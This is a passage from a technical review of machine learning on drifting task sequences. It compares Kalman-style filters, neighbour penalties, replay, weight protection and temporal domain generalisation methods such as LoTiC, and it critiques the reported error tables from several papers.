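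Because N depends on the fastest-changing component, the theorem's bound also doesn't reflect the benefit of separate gains. Suppose two components have effective sample sizes of 105 and 1,005, and each has a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. Their margins are 0.068 and 0.022, which add 0.090 to the worst-case error in the dual. With an N of 105 for both components, as the theorem assumes, the margins would add 0.137.

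Álvarez and colleagues looked for this benefit in artificial data with a boundary in five dimensions, whose coefficients changed either independently or all by the same amount. Their method had a lower error than two competing methods, but those differed from it in many other ways. Comparing it with the same filter using one shared gain would have isolated the effect.

### Yearbook and the two extremes

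Álvarez and colleagues compared their method with independent learning and pooling on Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits. When the goal was to classify portraits from only the last decade, their method had about the same error with three decades of 20 portraits each as pooling had with seven decades of 20. When the goal was a classifier for every decade, their method with three decades of 40 portraits matched pooling with seven decades of 40. With 50 portraits per decade, adding decades increased the pooled classifier's error on the last decade but reduced the new method's error.

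Álvarez and colleagues (2023) divided the same portraits by year. With 100 yearly tasks of ten portraits each, forward and backward learning had a lower error than independent learning with 100 portraits per year. The effective sample size therefore increased more than tenfold, well above the limit of about 2.6 times with d fixed at its biased mean. This suggests that the code may correct for sampling noise, but classification error is too indirect a measure to confirm it.

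These comparisons leave out a well-chosen window over the nearest tasks, which would be a harder rival than either extreme.

### Results on thirteen collections

The main experiments in the 2025 paper use 13 public datasets. Seven are image collections and six are tables, which Álvarez and colleagues split into tasks of 300 consecutive records. They set aside 100 examples of each task for testing and drew 10 or 100 of the rest for training. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the errors over all tasks.

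On the tabular datasets, each classifier had to predict a task before seeing any of its examples. The three comparison methods were designed for concept drift. Condor and AUE combine several models and adjust the weight given to each, and DriftSurf starts a new model when it detects a change. On the image datasets, the methods had to classify examples from every task so far, and the comparison methods were designed for continual learning. GEM blocks updates that would increase the error on stored examples from old tasks. MER mixes such examples into the training for each new task. EWC penalises changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks.

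The table gives error rates in per cent, with the best of the three rivals at each sample size.

| Collection | Minimax method, n = 10 | Best rival, n = 10 | Minimax method, n = 100 | Best rival, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 0.59 | 1.06 (AUE) | 0.59 | 0.96 (DriftSurf) |
| Electricity prices | 38.8 | 38.9 (Condor) | 38.3 | 40.1 (Condor) |
| Airlines (flight delays) | 39.1 | 43.3 (Condor) | 38.7 | 43.4 (Condor) |
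| USPS (scanned digits) | 40.6 | 38.0 (DriftSurf) | 34.7 | 38.0 (DriftSurf) |
| Spam | 26.2 | 24.7 (Condor) | 20.8 | 26.3 (Condor) |
| Power supply (morning or afternoon) | 40.3 | 34.3 (Condor) | 29.0 | 33.1 (Condor) |
| Yearbook | 14.2 | 38.6 (MER) | 9.4 | 19.4 (MER) |
| Birds and snakes, growing image noise | 14.5 | 27.3 (MER) | 8.7 | 12.7 (MER) |
| DomainNet (vehicles) | 33.8 | 47.6 (MER) | 24.5 | 30.3 (MER) |
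| UTKFace | 10.3 | 12.1 (MER, EWC) | 10.3 | 12.1 (GEM) |
| CLEAR (three sports) | 8.2 | 20.5 (MER) | 4.1 | 7.4 (MER) |
| Rotated digits, in order | 37.0 | 36.3 (MER) | 21.0 | 32.0 (GEM) |
| Rotated digits, random order | 44.1 | 19.3 (MER) | 24.7 | 18.3 (MER) |

With 100 examples per task, the minimax method had the lowest error on every collection except the randomly ordered digits. With ten examples per task, it had the lowest error on eight of the 13 collections. The margin by which it was beaten on the ordered digits is small enough to be chance, but the margins on USPS, Spam and Power supply are larger than the variation between repetitions would explain.

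The Power supply result is surprising because sharing should help most when samples are small. If the tasks drifted slowly, a filter run over 99 of them would accumulate far more information than ten examples provide, and the error would depend little on n. But the error fell from 40.3% to 29.0% when n rose from 10 to 100, so either these tasks change quickly or the filter retained too little information from earlier tasks. In the 2023 experiments, where the method could also use the current task's ten examples and those of later tasks, its error on this collection was 30%.

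Backward learning beyond the adjacent task made little difference to accuracy. With ten examples per task, going from one backward step to five lowered the error by at most two percentage points on any of the six image collections with evolving tasks.

### Differences in features, settings and class frequencies

The large gaps on images may partly reflect differences in setup. The 2025 paper describes the pretrained ResNet18 features as part of the proposed method and doesn't specify what input the other methods received. If they had to learn from raw pixels, they would be at a severe disadvantage with only ten examples per task. The 2023 paper describes the features without limiting them to one method, which suggests that all methods used them in those experiments.

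The methods were also tuned differently. The competing methods ran with their authors' default settings, which may not suit such small tasks. Álvarez and colleagues chose the margin for their own method on artificial data and used the same value for all the real collections.

The 2023 results on Yearbook were much closer. With ten portraits per task, the minimax method had an error of 13%, Condor 14%, MER 16% and GEM 18%. In 2025 the minimax method's error was almost the same, but MER's rose to 38.6% and GEM's to 43.5%. The earlier version split Yearbook into 126 yearly tasks instead of ten decades, so the other methods could learn from 1,260 portraits instead of 100. This probably explains most of GEM's rise, because its error barely changed on three other image collections that had the same tasks in both papers.

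It doesn't fully explain MER's result, since MER's error also rose by about ten percentage points on those three collections, for no stated reason. The 2025 image comparison also didn't include Condor, the strongest rival on Yearbook in 2023. The difference of 24 percentage points in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how much the method gains by modelling drift.

Some of the competing methods may have learned very little. On UTKFace, MER and EWC both had an error of exactly 12.13% at both sample sizes, with no variation between repetitions. This would happen if both methods always predicted the same label, but only if about 88% of the test faces had that label. That would be a surprising imbalance between men and women, and the paper doesn't report class frequencies. With ten examples per task, EWC's error was 49% on Yearbook, where guessing between two labels gives 50%, and 63% on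 CLEAR, where guessing among three gives 67%.

Error rates are also a weak measure for bank fraud. If about 1% of applications are fraudulent, a classifier that never predicts fraud has an error of about 1%, close to the competing methods' errors. The number of frauds each method caught would be more informative. On Power supply, DriftSurf and AUE have identical errors and standard deviations at both sample sizes, so either they made equivalent predictions or one set of results is a copying mistake.

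The six competing methods date from 2013 to 2021. Few later tests, if any, seem to compare the minimax method with newer ones.

### Digits in random order

The method is poorly suited to the randomly ordered digits, because the tasks are interchangeable, with angles from the full circle, and their order carries no information. With ten examples per task, MER's error was 19.3% and the method's was 44.1%, which is worse than always answering "not greater than 5" (40% if the ten digits are equally common). With 100 examples per task, the errors were closer, at 18.3% for MER and 24.7% for the method, because each task's own sample was more informative.

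Part of the problem is that the filter gives recent tasks extra weight for no reason. Suppose the true averages of interchangeable tasks have variance 0.1 and the sampling variance is also 0.1. A filter that treats the sequence as a random walk, with the correct squared difference between neighbours, has a squared error of 0.069, compared with 0.1 from learning each task alone. Moving each sample average halfway towards the overall mean would reduce the error to 0.050.

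A larger part probably comes from what each method shares between tasks. The minimax method describes a digit by its pixel values and shares only their averages. Averages for an upright digit give little information about the same digit on its side. MER trains one network on stored examples from many angles, and a network can learn features that work for all of them. Random order even helps MER, because a few tasks soon cover most of the circle, so each new angle is close to one already in memory. When the angles came in order, MER's error rose to 36.3%, and GEM also did worse than in random order.

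The two digit collections differ in their range of angles as well as their order, since the ordered angles cover only half the circle. Shuffling the 60 ordered tasks would have isolated the effect of order.

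## Sharing model weights and predicting the next task

Filters and smoothers share information between tasks through feature averages. Most classifiers used in practice, such as neural networks, instead have weights that training adjusts to reduce a loss, a smooth measure of error on the examples. Tasks can share these weights too, and the result again depends on which tasks the learner treats as similar and how quickly old tasks lose influence. If the weights change regularly from task to task, the learner can also extrapolate them to a task that has no examples yet.

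### Penalties that link neighbouring tasks

The simplest method gives each task its own weight vector θⱼ and penalises differences between neighbours. The learner chooses all the vectors together to minimise

Σ Lⱼ(θⱼ) + λ · Σ ‖θⱼ₊₁ − θⱼ‖²,

where Lⱼ is the loss on task j's sample and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is independent per-task learning. As λ grows, the vectors become equal and the result approaches pooling.

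In the threshold example, the only weight is the threshold, and the quadratic loss (θⱼ − τ̂ⱼ)² measures its distance from the sample midpoint. For a task in the middle of the sequence, setting the derivative to zero gives

θⱼ = ( τ̂ⱼ + λ·(θⱼ₋₁ + θⱼ₊₁) ) / (1 + 2λ).

With λ = s/d = 100, solving these equations for all tasks gives each task's own sample a weight of 0.050. The weight is multiplied by 0.905 for each step away from that task in the sequence. These are exactly the smoother's weights, so the squared error is again 0.0050.

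The two methods agree because they solve the same problem. If the steps and sampling errors are normally distributed, minimising the penalised sum finds the most probable path of midpoints given the samples. For normal distributions, this is also the average path, which the smoother calculates. Both methods use only the variances of the steps and errors, so they agree for other distributions too. The same holds for weight vectors in least-squares regression, where the loss is quadratic and its curvature reflects how precisely the sample determines each weight. For common classification losses, the two methods agree only approximately.

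The right λ depends on d, so an error in d also leads to an error in λ. Using the uncorrected estimate of d, 0.201 instead of 0.001, would lower λ from 100 to 0.5.

Many multi-task methods use a different penalty, λ·Σ ‖θⱼ − c‖², which pulls every task's weights θⱼ towards a common centre c. This suits interchangeable tasks, for which the best linear estimate moves each sample average part of the way to the overall mean. The penalty doesn't depend on the order of the tasks.

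For drifting tasks, the common centre becomes less useful as the sequence grows. In the threshold example, the best λ gives an average squared error of 0.015 over 100 tasks and 0.063 over 1,000, because the midpoints have spread out and most are far from the centre. The penalty on neighbours gives an error between 0.005 and 0.006 in both cases.

*A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013), an earlier paper by Pentina and Lampert, generalises the common centre. The learner uses the observed tasks to find a starting distribution over classifiers that should suit new tasks. The guarantee requires the tasks to be interchangeable.

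### Replay, weight protection and warm starts

Continual learning methods often keep a single set of weights and update it task by task. Their update rules imply an assumption about task order that is rarely stated.

Replay, the approach behind MER, reuses stored examples from old tasks. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, divide a memory of M examples equally among T tasks and limit the average increase in loss over all the old tasks. A running total tracks how far forgetting has exceeded the limit, and a larger total gives the old tasks more weight in the next update. Raising the tuning parameter V improves the guarantee for the current task but loosens the bound on forgetting.

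The order of the old tasks doesn't affect the memory shares or the average, so a task 100 places back counts as much as the previous one. The guarantees of Shah and colleagues weaken as drift makes the losses change more between tasks, but the method doesn't use the fact that recent tasks are more similar to the current one. The rate of forgetting depends on how much of each update comes from memory. A memory that keeps only recent tasks would act as a sliding window.

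Weight-protection methods such as EWC penalise changes to important weights instead of storing old examples. In the threshold example, suppose every task adds the same amount of importance and none is ever removed. The k-th update then moves the threshold 1/k of the way to the new sample midpoint, so the result is the plain average of all k midpoints. This is pooling, or equivalently a filter with d = 0.

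Some versions keep a separate penalty around each earlier solution, which counts the oldest tasks more than once. After three tasks, the samples contribute 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 of the solution, from oldest to newest. If the learner instead multiplies the accumulated importance by a factor γ at each task, the method becomes a filter with a long-run gain of 1 − γ. In the threshold example, the best γ is 0.905. Importance measures how precisely the old samples determined a weight, but not how quickly the best value of that weight drifts, so γ has to be set from an estimate of d.

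A warm start uses no penalty at all. The learner starts from the previous weights and takes N steps of gradient descent on the new sample. For a quadratic loss with curvature a and learning rate η, each step removes a fraction ηa of the remaining distance to the sample's best weights. The whole update is therefore a filter step with gain

K = 1 − (1 − ηa)ᴺ.

With ηa = 0.01, ten steps give a gain of 0.096, almost exactly the best value in the threshold example, and 100 steps give 0.63. The training schedule therefore determines how fast the learner forgets, though people usually choose it for other reasons. In a network, the gain also differs between directions and is highest where the loss is steepest. This is sensible because the new sample determines those directions best, but the gain still does not depend on the drift.

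The table compares the methods on the last of 100 tasks in the threshold example, assuming replay has room for every old example.

| Method | Weight on latest sample | Weight on sample 50 tasks earlier | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour penalty, λ = 100 | 0.095 | 0.0006 | 0.0095 |
| Common-centre penalty, best λ | 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Replay, half of the loss from old tasks | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
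| Weight protection, no discounting | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| Warm start, 10 steps | 0.096 | 0.0006 | 0.0095 |
| Warm start, 100 steps | 0.63 | less than 0.0001 | 0.047 |

These figures are for the latest task only. Replay and weight protection are also meant to keep old tasks accurate, and equal weights make more sense for that purpose. But no single threshold suits every task once their midpoints have drifted apart. If the learner knows which task an input belongs to, as with faces of known age, it can use separate thresholds linked by a penalty instead of compromising on one.

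### Learning a rule for transfer

Pentina and Lampert proposed in 2015 that when the source of tasks changes, a learner can carry forward a transfer rule, a procedure that produces a classifier for each task using the samples from that task and the previous one. The learner tries a set of rules on the tasks seen so far and looks for one that will also work on the next pair of tasks.

The first analysis covers tasks that come from a fixed source but depend on one another, such as predicting the results of chess games when the same player appears in several. The dependence slows learning by a factor of √w, where w measures how many groups are needed to keep dependent tasks apart. If each task depends only on its immediate neighbours, the odd-numbered tasks are independent of each other, and so are the even-numbered ones, so w = 2 and the guarantee is only slightly weaker. In a random walk,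 every task depends on every other, so w equals the number of tasks and the bound gives no information however long the sequence.

For a changing source, they replace independence with an assumption of constant quality. For every rule A in the set,

E[ error of A on task j | everything up to task j−2 ] = er(A), the same for every j.

The tasks may change, but a rule's expected error must stay the same. In the threshold example, a random walk with constant d and a steady trend both satisfy this condition. Seasonal tasks generally violate it, because a rule that works well from May to June may work badly from December to January.

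The learner ends up with a distribution Q over rules, having fixed another distribution P before seeing any data. Let êr(Q) be the average training error over the tasks so far. With k tasks of n examples each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

er(Q) ≤ êr(Q) + [ 1/√(k−1) + 1/((k−1)√n) ]·KL(Q‖P) + (1/√n)·[ average of KL(Qⱼ‖Pⱼ) ] + (1/√n)·[ 1/8 + ln(2/δ)/(k−1) ] + (1 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / (2√(k−1)).

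KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Qⱼ is the distribution over classifiers that the rule produces for task j, and Pⱼ is a reference distribution chosen without using task j's sample. One choice for Pⱼ is the previous task's result, which makes the KL term small when consecutive solutions are similar. More tasks reduce the uncertainty about the rule, but the terms divided by √n alone shrink only if each task has more examples.

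The bound is loose for short sequences. With 11 tasks and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 1.32, and it falls below 0.5 only at 72 tasks. But the learner can calculate the whole right-hand side and choose the rule that minimises it, which may be useful even when the value exceeds 1.

Pentina and Lampert tested this on points in a plane that rotate by 30 degrees per task. Each rule rotates the previous sample by some angle and trains a linear classifier on both samples together. With ten examples per task and 2 to 11 tasks to learn from, the learned angle gave an average error of 14.2% on the next task, compared with 15.0% for independent learning and 13.5% for the true angle. Learning the angle therefore achieved about half of the improvement that the true angle gave. They give no result for combining the samples without rotation, which would show how much of the improvement came from learning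 the angle.

A two-sample rule also can't accumulate information over many tasks. In the threshold example, the best combination of two samples has a squared error of 0.050, while the filter reaches 0.0095. But a transfer rule can learn a regular direction of change, which a filter for a random walk doesn't model.

The 2015 bound contains only training errors and divergences between distributions that the learner chose, so the objection by Álvarez and colleagues that earlier bounds depend on distances nobody can compute doesn't apply to it. A fairer criticism is that the 2015 bound keeps a term that shrinks only with more tasks, whereas their own bound approaches its ideal value as n grows, for any number of tasks. But the 2015 bound covers an unseen future task, and the number of tasks seen so far limits how much a learner can know about such a task. Later work on predicting future tasks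 mostly uses much larger models and tests them by experiment.

### Tracking the rate of change

A forecaster needs a classifier before the new task has any examples, so any lag in the estimate goes directly into the forecast. Suppose the midpoint rises by v at every task and a filter with gain K lags behind it by L. The next rise makes the lag L + v, and the new sample removes a fraction K of it. Once the lag has settled,

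L = (1 − K)·(L + v), which gives L = v·(1 − K)/K.

This causes the earlier lag of 0.30, where v = 0.032 and K = 0.095. For the next task, the lag grows to v/K, or 0.33.

Álvarez and colleagues extend their filter to track the rate of change, using a method from radar tracking. With equally spaced tasks, each component has an estimated level f and an estimated rate r. The learner adds the rate to the old level and compares the result with the new sample average:

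eⱼ = τ̂ⱼ − (fⱼ₋₁ + rⱼ₋₁),

fⱼ = fⱼ₋₁ + rⱼ₋₁ + K·eⱼ,

rⱼ = rⱼ₋₁ + G·eⱼ.

If the tasks are unequally spaced, the learner multiplies the rate by the time between them. The rate may itself change at random, and the Kalman filter calculates both gains from the variances. On a steady trend, the errors eⱼ move r towards v until the lag disappears.

The next table shows how this helps and hurts forecasts in a long sequence of the threshold example, with K = 0.095 and G = 0.0048. Each entry is the squared error of a forecast.

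| True movement and forecast | Level only | Level and rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, next task | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Random walk, ten tasks ahead | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Steady trend, next task | 0.116 | 0.008 |
| Steady trend, ten tasks ahead | 0.386 | 0.013 |

Tracking the rate when there is no trend increases the error for the next task by about a quarter, while ignoring a real trend makes it about 15 times as large. A forecaster who suspects a trend and has a long history should therefore usually track the rate.

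With a short history, however, the estimated rate of change is very noisy. If each sample average has sampling variance s, extending a straight line through two of them gives a forecast with variance 5s, compared with s/2 for their mean. Extending a quadratic through three gives 19s. The filter reduces these errors by changing its rate only gradually, but its rate is also noisy at the start of a sequence.

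Álvarez and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. With ten examples per task, tracking the rate of change (order 1) lowered the error overall but raised it in the early tasks. Also tracking the change in the rate (order 2) could do worse than order 1. They attribute this to the extra quantities to estimate. The data were the Yearbook portraits according to the text, but rotated digits according to the figure's caption. The digits have a built-in trend of three degrees per task, so an improvement on them would be expected. An improvement on ten decades of portraits would be better evidence that real tasks have usable trends.

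### Weights as a function of time

Research on temporal domain generalisation extends this kind of forecasting to neural networks. The aim is to train on past tasks, called "domains" in this literature, and perform well on future ones without any of their data. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights fitted to each task as the best weights at that time plus an error, just as a sample average is the true mean plus sampling noise.

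Their 2025 method, FreKoo, applies a Fourier transform to the path of each weight over equally spaced tasks. It continues the strongest frequencies into the future and discourages rapid changes in the rest. FreKoo++ replaces the fixed frequencies with learned ones and works with irregularly spaced tasks. It compresses the weights into a shorter vector z, which it models as a sum of modes:

z(t) = Σ cₘ·exp(λₘt).

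The real part of each complex number λₘ makes the mode grow or decay, and the imaginary part makes it oscillate. A mode with a twelve-month period would let a flight-delay classifier return to its January weights every January, which no method based on recency does.

Small errors in λₘ build up as the forecast extends, and the bounds of Yu and colleagues reflect this. If the learner estimates a yearly cycle as 12.5 months long, the forecast is 14 degrees out of phase after one year and 72 degrees after five. Slow movement can also be unpredictable. A random walk moves mostly at low frequencies, but its next step is unpredictable, so a learner that continues the walk's recent slow movement will extend a trend that doesn't exist.

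Predicting every weight of a large network is expensive, even if training changes only a small part of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, insert a small matrix between them that changes with time. Their method is called LoTiC, and its update at time t is

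ΔW(t) = B·F(t)·A, with F(t) = exp(tG).

Here exp is the matrix exponential, and G is a learned matrix, typically 8 by 8. All the tasks share B and A, so the method only has to extrapolate F to future times. If G is zero, F is the identity matrix at every time, and LoTiC becomes ordinary LoRA trained on the pooled tasks.

Sharing B and A also avoids an ambiguity. Different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product, so a learner that trains a separate pair for each task can end up with different pairs even if the classifiers are the same. A forecasting method would then have to separate real drift from arbitrary changes in representation. LoTiC is also much smaller. On a network of 66 million weights, it added 1,152 trainable numbers to a LoRA update of about 225,000, while a version of FreKoo needed 697 million in total to predict the same update.

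### Continuing a known rotation

Cai and colleagues first tested LoTiC on tasks that drift along a known path. One collection, two-moons, consists of points in two interleaved crescents, and the other consists of handwritten digits. Each has 20 tasks of 200 examples, and each task is rotated 18 degrees further than the one before. The researchers trained the methods on only the first 15 tasks and then tested them on the last five.

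On two-moons, LoTiC's error was between 0.6% and 2.4% with three networks of up to eight billion weights. The best competing method for each network had an error between 11.8% and 13.7%. On the digits, LoTiC's errors with two networks were 8.6% and 7.3%, compared with 18.7% and 15.5% for the best competing methods.

These results show that LoTiC can find a regular path from 15 small samples and continue it for another 90 degrees. Koodos, an earlier method applied to the same LoRA weights, fitted the observed two-moons tasks as well as LoTiC did and remained accurate on the first future task, but its boundary then stopped rotating.

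However, the test suits LoTiC unusually well because a matrix exponential can represent rotation at constant speed exactly. The test doesn't show whether real tasks follow such paths, or how well LoTiC works when the steps are random. In the threshold example, a straight line fitted to the latest 100 tasks of a random walk predicts the next midpoint with a squared error of about 0.019, compared with 0.011 for the filter. Adding random changes to the rotation angle would test how much irregularity LoTiC can handle.

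### Averaging models from different times

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, take a more cautious approach. They train one model on all the tasks and then fine-tune it on each task in turn, from latest to earliest, with a weight-protection penalty. This gives one "expert" per task. They summarise the differences between the experts with a few principal components and forecast where the next task's model would lie. The final model is a weighted average of the experts, with expert i receiving a weight proportional to

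(d_max − dᵢ)ʳ,

where dᵢ is its distance from the forecast, d_max is the largest such distance, and r controls how strongly the weights favour the closest experts.

The forecast affects only these weights, so the final model always lies between the experts. Suppose five experts lie at positions 1 to 5 on a line and the forecast is 6. The average is at 4.0 with r = 1 and at 4.8 with r = 5. The method therefore lags behind a steady trend even more than the latest expert does. But averaging also reduces the random error in the experts and limits the harm from a bad forecast.

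On six collections, the averaged model's mean accuracy on future tasks was 0.6 to 7.5 percentage points higher than that of a single model trained on the pooled tasks. It was 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than that of DiWA, which averages models without using their order. The comparison with DiWA better shows how much using the order helps, although the two methods also train their models differently.

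Liu and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 69% over earlier temporal methods. This matches their result on CLEAR-100, where the new method's accuracy on the first future task was 67.4% and that of LSSAE, an earlier method, was 39.8%. Pooling reached 63.9%, so the 69% improvement mostly reflects LSSAE's low accuracy.

### Results on real sequences

Cai and colleagues included the method of Liu and colleagues in their tests on real data. They used the portraits from 1930 to 1969 as 20 training tasks and tested the methods on those from 1970 to 2013. They trained on four years of news headlines and tested on the next three, and trained on ten years of scientific preprint titles and tested on the next six. The table gives average error rates in per cent on the future tasks. The warm start updates one LoRA model from year to year without replay.

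| Data and network size | Pooling | Warm start | Experts averaged | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, 86 million | 13.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Portraits, 0.3 billion | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| Headlines, 66 million | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| Headlines, 0.6 billion | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
| Headlines, 8 billion | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| Preprints, 66 million | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
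| Preprints, 0.6 billion | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Preprints, 8 billion | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

LoTiC had the lowest error in seven of these eight settings, all but the largest network on preprints, where the warm start did better. With the largest network on headlines, LoTiC's advantage over pooling was only 0.3 percentage points, about the size of the variation between repetitions. Its gains were clearest on portraits, which had the longest training sequence and probably have steady trends in clothing, hair and photography. LoTiC also did best on a task of continuing news articles.

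Even on the portraits, the source of the gain is uncertain. LoTiC might predict future changes correctly, or it might fit the later training years better than a pooled model can. Holding F(t) at its 1969 value and testing that model on later portraits would distinguish these explanations. The experiments on LoTiC's design don't settle the question, because the versions that let B, A or both change with time largely failed to learn. Their errors ranged from 33% to 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

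Averaging experts did worse than pooling on the portraits here, although Liu and colleagues found it 7.5 points better on portraits from the same collection. The two studies used different networks and split the data differently, so the ranking of these methods depends strongly on the setup.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, found much less benefit from predicting weights. They tested simpler methods on news, preprints, satellite images and portraits, with models of up to 770 million weights. Each method had only the saved weights from earlier periods, with no old examples and no future data for choosing settings. Some methods averaged the saved weights or shrank the latest ones towards zero. Others continued the latest change:

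θ̃ = θₜ + α·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

No method consistently beat using the latest model. Shrinking the weights was the only method that never made performance clearly worse. The best α was sometimes negative, which means going back towards the previous weights worked better than continuing forward.

A trend can be present even when α is negative. In the threshold example, the best α for a random walk is −0.50, because averaging two samples reduces the noise. It is still −0.49 for a steady trend of 0.032 per task. A learner must combine many tasks to use a trend this slow. Madaan and colleagues' models had far more data per period, but training also adds noise, because quite different weights can represent the same classifier.

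The study came before LoTiC and didn't test methods like it, which learn from the examples of all past tasks together. LoTiC's tests met one of the study's main requirements, since Cai and colleagues chose their settings without using future data. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Extrapolating from the difference between two saved models is unreliable, but fitting one constrained path to a long sequence can help if the tasks follow a trend.
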